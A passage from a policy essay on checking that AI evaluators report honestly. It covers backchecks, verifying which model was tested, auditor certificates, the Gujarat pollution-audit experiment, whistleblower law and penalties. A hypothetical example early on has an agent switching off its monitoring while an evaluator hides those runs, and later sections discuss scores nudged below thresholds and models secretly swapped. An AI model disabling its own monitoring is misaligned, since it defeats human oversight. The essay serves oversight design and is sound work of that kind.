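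### Rerunning a sample of tests

The most direct check on a false record is a backcheck, in which the inspector repeats some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an inspector of AI auditors could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first.

Take the evaluator that logged 20 good runs and hid the bad ones. If the inspector runs the test another 20 times, it has a 96 percent chance of seeing the agent switch off its monitoring at least once, and on average will see this three times. That is enough to correct the public claim that the agent never does it.

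Proving that the evaluator lied is much harder. Suppose the inspector sees three incidents in 20 runs, and the evaluator reported none in 20. If both sets of runs had the same underlying rate, all three incidents would fall in the inspector's set about 12 percent of the time, so an honest evaluator could easily have seen none. More reruns help only up to a point, because the evaluator did only 20 runs. Repeating other tests from the same report helps more. If the underlying rates were the same, three unrelated tests would all come out this way only about 1 time in 650.

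If the model is no longer available, the inspector can't rerun the evaluation, but it can still rescore the stored transcripts with the evaluator's code and give a sample of them to new graders who have not seen the original scores. This would catch an evaluator that marked failures as passes, but not one that invented the transcripts.

### Which model did the evaluator test?

Rerunning an evaluation requires the same model, and a matching name does not guarantee that. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, making it noticeably more flattering, then reversed the update within four days, all without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that when a rerun fails under these conditions, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong, the methods differed or the system had changed.

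Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's own labels solve the problem. Until recently, some OpenAI services returned a code with each answer identifying the set-up that produced it. Over two months in spring 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Even names that include a date, which researchers treat as fixed versions, returned many different codes. The steadiest returned 37, and the most common accounted for only 19 percent of its answers.

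An inspector couldn't use these codes to confirm that it had the same model the evaluator had tested. The models themselves may not have kept changing. A new code may mean only that the request went to different hardware, and OpenAI has never documented exactly what the codes cover.

Other researchers try to identify a model from its answers. Most of this work deals with resellers that advertise an expensive model and secretly serve a cheap one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a study in which about 46 percent of unofficial resellers' services failed an identity check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that had replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of difficult science questions, the substitute scored 43 percent and the real model 45 percent, so rerunning that test alone would probably not have revealed the swap. The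 difference was clearer on competition mathematics, where the substitute scored 3 percent and the real model 14 percent.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a hidden instruction can usually make a model give a false name, and that the question can't distinguish larger and smaller models of the same family or detect a compressed copy. Carefully chosen questions work better, and Ristea and Mavroudis report that one tool needs eight of them to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy. But a developer that recognizes the questions can tune a different model to answer them the same way. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to address this by giving a trusted auditor secret material for the check.

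An inspector that can run its own copy of the real model can use a stronger method, which is to calculate how likely that model would have been to write each answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this to catch a service that swaps models on only some requests. The main danger is a false accusation, because an honest service may use a different randomness setting or an undisclosed instruction, which will make its answers look unlike those from the inspector's copy.

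Trusted hardware would give stronger proof, since any change to the model or its settings would change the signed statement. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that this approach needs the developer's cooperation and a lot of engineering, and does not protect against a developer that controls the whole signing system.

Until that exists, the developer could store each tested version with its full settings and file a hash of the package on the day testing starts. The inspector would rerun tests on the stored copy and use the likelihood method to check that the copy could have produced the evaluator's transcripts. The same check might detect transcripts the evaluator had invented, although *API-TAIL* was not designed for that and this use would need testing first. The check would not show whether the evaluator had selected real transcripts for their results.

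### Certificates for AI auditors in 2026

A record can be complete and accurate even when the work it describes was incompetent. Audit firms relied on exams to show that their staff were competent, but staff shared the answers or, more recently, got them from AI. Several organizations now certify people or firms to audit AI, which raises the question of whether their tests are harder to cheat on.

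ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 46 percent of the exam covers AI operations, 33 percent governance and risk, and 21 percent auditing tools and techniques. Candidates can take it at a test center or at home under remote supervision, but those in India, mainland China and Hong Kong must go to a center. ISACA can cancel the score or certificate of anyone who cheats.

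O*NET OnLine's *Certification* page shows that holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, without retaking the exam. Three years is a long time in AI, and the audit firms' staff did much of their cheating in continuing education.

ISTQB, which certifies software testers, offers a certificate in testing AI systems. Its *CT-AI Version 2.0* page says candidates need ISTQB's foundation certificate but no AI expertise. The course includes practical exercises, but the exam listed in Certible's *ISTQB® CT AI Testing* is 40 multiple-choice questions in an hour.

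Other schemes cover AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for using AI. TRECCERT certifies individuals to audit these systems and is accredited by an American national board. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reports that four firms worldwide are accredited by the joint Australian and New Zealand body to certify companies' systems. Such an audit can establish that a company has a procedure for testing its models, but not that the tests are any good.

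Singapore's scheme comes closer. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which was due to open by the third quarter of 2026, accredits firms that test AI applications. It checks the services each firm claims to offer against published guidelines, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation charges no fees, so it doesn't lose income when it turns a firm down. But the scheme is aimed at ordinary business uses such as finance and hiring, and it does not test individuals. When Singapore announced it in May, the foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

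Britain is at an earlier stage. Following DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a new consortium is spending its first year on a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills AI assurance needs. In June the industry group techUK wrote that the field had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*). It expects a certificate to follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

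None of the existing certificates tests whether someone can find out what a frontier model is capable of, or notice that a colleague's evaluation has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation program for that purpose, but it has not been set up.

### Four ways to test an evaluator

The cheapest defense against shared answers is a large question bank. Suppose each exam draws 40 questions at random from a bank of 500. A candidate who gets one colleague's full set of answers will have seen about three of their own 40 questions. With answers from ten colleagues, that rises to about 23. A bank only delays the point at which shared answers cover much of the exam, so it works only if someone keeps replacing the questions. It also doesn't stop a candidate from asking an AI, which doesn't need to have seen the question before.

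Supervising exams in person prevents candidates from using AI to cheat. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which has more than 500,000 students according to The Accountant, ended most remote exams in March 2026 because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the association now allows them only in exceptional cases, such as medical need or the lack of a nearby center. If the largest users of remote exams are giving them up, a new certificate for AI evaluators shouldn't start with them, especially since AI evaluators know better than accountants what the latest tools can do.

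In March, ISO (2026) revised its standard for organizations that certify people and added rules on the use of AI. PJLA's *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* says the new edition also covers remote supervision. Exams that follow the standard should be harder to cheat on. But even a perfectly supervised multiple-choice exam shows only that candidates know the material, such as what a control group is, and not that they would notice if one were missing.

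Oral questioning tests staff more directly on their own work. An examiner picks an evaluation that the candidate helped to run, opens the sealed log and asks about particular decisions, such as why the candidate discarded run 12 or what they would have concluded if the model had refused the first prompt. Answers from a colleague are of little use because the colleague worked on something else. An AI could help the candidate rehearse, or feed them answers through an earpiece on a video call, so the examiner should choose the decisions on the day and ask about them in person. Oral questioning would also expose an expert who had put their name on a report but left the work to others.

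The test's weakness is that examiners can be swayed by how well a candidate speaks. A fluent candidate can make poor work sound thoughtful, and a nervous one can make good work sound careless. Having two examiners mark separately before they compare notes would reduce the problem but double the cost. The test also doesn't suit newcomers, who have no work of their own to discuss.

The fourth method is to give candidates evaluation records in which the examiner has planted flaws. One record might have 17 runs where the plan called for 20. In another, the scoring code might count a crash as a safe response, or the model version might change halfway through. Some of the records should be sound, or a candidate could pass by calling every record flawed. If half of 20 records are flawed and the pass mark is 16 correct verdicts, someone who guesses at random has a 0.6 percent chance of passing. Candidates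 should also have to identify the flaw in each record they reject.

Candidates could use AI in this test, because they will use it at work. But if an AI can find every flaw unaided, a candidate can pass without knowing how to find them. The examiner should first try each record on the leading AI models, and keep only the records where the models miss the flaw or report one that isn't there. As the models improve, the examiner will have to replace records, perhaps every few months, and good ones take experts a long time to write.

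| Method | Survives answer sharing? | Survives AI assistance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question bank, unsupervised | Only for a while | No |
| Supervised exam with fresh questions | Yes | Yes in an exam hall, doubtful at home |
| Oral questioning on the person's own work | Yes | Mostly, if face to face |
| Records with planted flaws | Yes, until the records leak | Yes, if the examiner removes records that AI can solve alone |

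I would use a supervised exam to test the basics, and have anyone who signs an evaluation also look for flaws planted in records. The inspector would question staff orally during visits. This is practical only because the field is small. A few hundred people could take such tests each year, but not the hundreds of thousands of staff at the Big Four.

Testing individuals may also fail to show whether a team can do the work. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* notes that one person rarely has all the skills needed to audit an AI management system, which range from machine learning to law. The same is surely true of testing a model for biological weapons risks. The examiner could instead give the flawed records to a whole team, have its members divide the work as they do on real evaluations, and see whether the biologist's doubts reach the person who writes the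 conclusion.

An evaluator should not run its own staff tests, since the audit firms ran their own exams and benefited when everyone passed. An outside examiner that depends on candidates' fees has a milder version of the same conflict of interest, which is an argument for Singapore's decision not to charge.

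## Finding gaming that gets through and making it costly

Secret draws and sealed records won't stop every evaluator from cheating. If an evaluator invents transcripts before sealing the record, for example, the record will pass every test for later changes. An inspector can catch some of these evaluators with backchecks. The best evidence that backchecks make auditors more honest comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

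### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the results unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

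The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could no longer choose an auditor who would write a lenient report. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

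The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for boiler particulates, but the backchecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had also reported 73 percent of the plants as just inside the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the backchecks found only 19 percent in that range.

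Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just inside the particulate limit when only 14 percent were. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

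About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

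Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheckers were, so some of the auditors' low readings may have been accurate. But plants had this advance notice under both systems, so it can't easily explain why false reports fell.

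### What an AI inspector could copy

Backchecks are the easiest part to copy, provided the inspector has access to the models. The inspector could also borrow from the bonus formula, which averaged the gap between auditor and backcheck readings over nine pollutants, so random errors cancelled out while a consistent bias remained.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model misbehaved in 12 of 100 runs, and the inspector counts 20 in another 100. Even if the evaluator reported honestly, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 1 time in 16, so one such gap is weak evidence of gaming. But if the evaluator's figures average 8 points below the inspector's over ten such tests, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. An inspector should therefore keep a running total of the differences for each evaluator.

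Random assignment would require a law, because developers now decide which evaluators to admit and on what terms. The draw would also have to be limited to evaluators qualified for the particular test, or a cybersecurity team might be assigned to test for biological weapons risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and evaluators surely need time to learn an AI developer's.

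Paying evaluators centrally would need funding, such as a levy on developers. It would help less in AI than in Gujarat, because evaluators depend on developers more for access than for fees. Only a legal right of access would change their dependence for access.

Paying for accuracy is the riskiest part to copy. A pollution reading has a right answer, but much of an evaluator's value lies in finding problems nobody else thought to look for. An evaluator paid more for matching the backcheck has a reason to avoid unusual tests. An inspector could limit the bonus to standard tests that anyone can repeat. It would also have to watch the backcheckers, since Duflo and colleagues warn that theirs might have colluded with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

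### Warning signs and their innocent causes

Backchecks are expensive, so an inspector needs some idea of where to use them. One sign of gaming is results that bunch just within a limit. In Gujarat, backchecks found that plants' true readings were widely spread. This ruled out two innocent explanations for the bunching in the reported readings: that plants had spent just enough on cleaner equipment to comply, and that officials had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet.

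The same doubt would arise in AI. Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and an evaluator's last eight scores all fall between 44 and 49 percent. The evaluator may be nudging its scores down, or the developer may have kept adjusting its models until they scored below the threshold. Staff exam scores can bunch just above a pass mark simply because people who fail retake the exam until they pass.

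Another sign of gaming is that the work selected for inspection looks far better than the rest, as with the seven bank audits that KPMG secretly prepared. An honest evaluator can produce the same pattern by putting its best people on the most important models, which inspectors are also most likely to choose, or the selected work may have been easier. The PCAOB mistook two of KPMG's doctored audits for examples of good practice, so an inspector should backcheck a sudden success before praising it.

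A burst of edits after notice of an inspection is suspicious but can be innocent. Notice prompts honest people to open a file and discover that a page is missing, and moving files to a new system can give them all new dates. The inspector can compare the selected files with others that the evaluator closed at about the same time. If only the selected files changed, the notice probably caused the edits. The inspector then has to read them, allowing openly dated notes but requiring a very good explanation for any changed score.

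Even a fairly reliable warning sign will mostly flag honest work if cheating is rare. Suppose evaluators have doctored 10 of 200 files, and the sign appears in 80 percent of doctored files and 10 percent of honest ones. It would flag 8 doctored files and 19 honest ones. Such a sign is good enough for choosing which work to backcheck but not for punishing anyone.

### How the audit firms' misconduct came out

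| Case | First sign | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KPMG's stolen lists, US | A partner grew suspicious when a colleague warned her of an inspection | The firm's top lawyer knew within about a week, and the firm told the PCAOB |
| Deloitte Brazil's altered files | Inspectors noticed the save dates | Partners lied until a senior manager gave evidence |
| KPMG's false papers, UK | The firm reported itself | One of the two deceptions had lasted about four years |
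| EY's exam cheating, US | An employee told a manager | Regulators waited about nine months to hear of it |
| KPMG's exam cheating, Netherlands | A whistleblower inside the firm | The firm corrected its false statements only after a second whistleblower came forward |

Inspectors found the first sign of misconduct themselves only at Deloitte Brazil. At the other firms, leaders decided when to tell the regulator, and some of those leaders had cheated too. An AI inspector should therefore run its own reporting channel that lets insiders answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous.

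The channel should also be open to the developer's staff. They can see from the servers how many runs an evaluator made, and they may have read a harsher first draft of its report. Anonymity does little to protect someone in a team of six, where everyone can guess who talked. So insiders also need legal protection against retaliation, and a rule that no confidentiality agreement can stop them from giving evidence to the inspector.

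### Whistleblower law for AI workers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some AI workers who report problems. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in losses.

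All employees can safely report a breach of SB 53, but only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear exactly who belongs to the second group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

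The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the whistleblower every month. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that developers must show the reports to directors at least quarterly, except any director whom a report accuses. That exception would have been useful at KPMG Netherlands.

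None of this would help someone who discovers a falsified evaluation much. A researcher at an evaluator does not work for the developer, so SB 53 doesn't cover them. An employee of the developer might not be protected either, because invented transcripts about a harmless model pose no catastrophic risk and may not put the developer in breach of the law.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which had not become law by August 2026, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls it the strongest federal proposal, mainly because it would protect people who report a serious danger that is not yet illegal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance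 and confidentiality agreements discourages reports. The bill would stop employers from enforcing such agreements against whistleblowers.

The bill has a similar gap for evaluators. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a researcher who reports a developer would have no protection against that developer, because the researcher works for someone else. They want the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

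Financial auditing has already had this problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected whistleblowers at public companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the law also covers contractors' employees.

Gitau and colleagues also propose fining organizations up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue for retaliation. The maximum fine would be $100 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but only $100,000 for an evaluator with $10 million. In the worst cases, they propose up to five years in prison for the people responsible, which would deter managers at both developers and evaluators.

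### Making the leak itself a crime

The KPMG fraud convictions were overturned because a secret inspection list did not count as "property". A statute can avoid that problem by prohibiting the act itself, so prosecutors don't have to show that the secret was property or that anyone lost money.

One offense would be to obtain, pass on or use an inspector's confidential selection information, knowing that it is confidential. The offense should cover partial lists, selection criteria and planned focus areas, since KPMG used all three. It should apply to everyone involved, including the inspector's staff, evaluators, developers and consultants. Using public information to guess what will be inspected would remain legal. Anyone who receives a leak and promptly reports it should not be punished. Otherwise, people who get a strange warning, as a KPMG partner did, may decide not to report it.

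A second offense would be to alter, destroy, invent or backdate any part of an evaluation record to mislead the inspector. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the original evaluation was bad. Federal law already punishes people who falsify records to obstruct a federal agency, but a nonprofit inspector modeled on the PCAOB might not count as one, so the statute should name the inspector. Courts should be able to go easier on a junior employee who followed orders, such as Pratik Paw at KPMG's British firm.

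These offenses would also protect whistleblowers. Retaliating against someone who truthfully reports a federal offense to a law enforcement officer is already a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. If falsifying an evaluation record were a federal offense, that protection would cover an evaluator's staff as well as a developer's.

Congress could add such a statute to one of the three proposals described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each of which would set up a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The paper also reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so the number of evaluations may grow well before any inspector exists.

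### Fines, bans, licenses and repeat inspections

Most cases would never reach a criminal court, so the inspector needs penalties of its own.

| Penalty | Example from auditing | Weakness with AI evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | $25 million for KPMG Netherlands | A small nonprofit can't pay much, and its donors bear the cost |
| Personal ban | Permanent bans for leaders at Deloitte Brazil and KPMG Netherlands | The field has few experts to replace them |
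| Loss of license | Raines & Fischer | Developers may have nowhere else to go |
| Repeat inspection at the evaluator's cost | KPMG's British firm had to pay for an outside review | Some of the models may no longer exist |

Fines are the least useful of these, because when inspectors rarely catch cheating, the fine needed to deter it may be more than a small evaluator can pay. A ban is easier to aim at the person who ordered the cheating, and it lets honest colleagues keep working.

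Repeat inspection should be the standard response because it also repairs some of the damage. Once an evaluator has falsified one record, nobody can rely on its others. If it published 12 reports in the past year and each takes 15 days to review, reviewing them all takes 180 days and costs $360,000 at $2,000 a day. For the most important reports, the inspector could hire another evaluator to redo the tests. If the model is no longer available, the inspector should publicly mark the report as unreliable.

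Any of these penalties can fail if the inspector loses the will to use them. After the PCAOB's chair left in July 2025, the Board finalized only five more cases over audit work that year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. More than 98 percent of the year's fines in such cases came before the change. (The departing chair may have hurried some cases through.)

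The SEC then cut the PCAOB's enforcement budget by 15 percent while setting up its own team to pursue auditors (Bloomberg, *SEC Targets Auditing Bad Actors With New Enforcement Team*, 2026). Enforcement may recover, since the PCAOB created five specialist units in November (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026). An inspector of AI evaluators would be less exposed to such swings in enforcement if the law made a repeat inspection automatic after any proven falsification.

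### Would heavy penalties discourage self-reporting?

A firm that expects a ruinous penalty may keep quiet and hope it isn't caught. Regulators usually offer a discount for self-reporting, but it may have to be large. KPMG's British firm paid £14.4 million instead of £20 million, partly because it had reported itself. If a firm cares only about the expected fine, a 28 percent discount makes confessing worthwhile only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 72 percent. Doubling both fines would not change that threshold, so the percentage discount matters more than the size of the fine.

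An extra penalty for hiding misconduct works better. KPMG Netherlands paid $25 million after making false statements, while its three Dutch rivals paid about $2.8 million each on average after cooperating. If a firm faced the larger fine for hiding misconduct and the smaller one for confessing, it would expect to pay less by confessing whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above about 11 percent. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch regulator had ordered the rivals to investigate themselves. Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, so a good reporting channel should also lead to more confessions.

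A reduced penalty won't encourage an evaluator to confess if it would still lose its license. The inspector should promise that an evaluator can keep its license if it reports misconduct before anyone else does and its current leaders were not responsible. Individuals who cheated would still face bans and would want the evaluator to stay silent, which is another reason to have a reporting channel they don't control.

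### When there are few evaluators to spare

In such a small field, closing an evaluator could leave developers with no independent check for a while. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because an evaluator that falsifies its records provides little assurance. But its honest staff and its knowledge of the developers' systems would be hard to replace quickly.

The inspector can use milder measures first. It could bar the evaluator from new work until an outside monitor is satisfied, as the PCAOB did with Deloitte Brazil. If it has to revoke a license, it could delay the revocation for a few months so that developers can find a replacement and staff can move to other evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that policymakers pay for training or encourage new entrants if too few auditors remain. That would also make the threat of revocation more believable, because an evaluator that knows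 nobody can replace it has little reason to fear losing its license.
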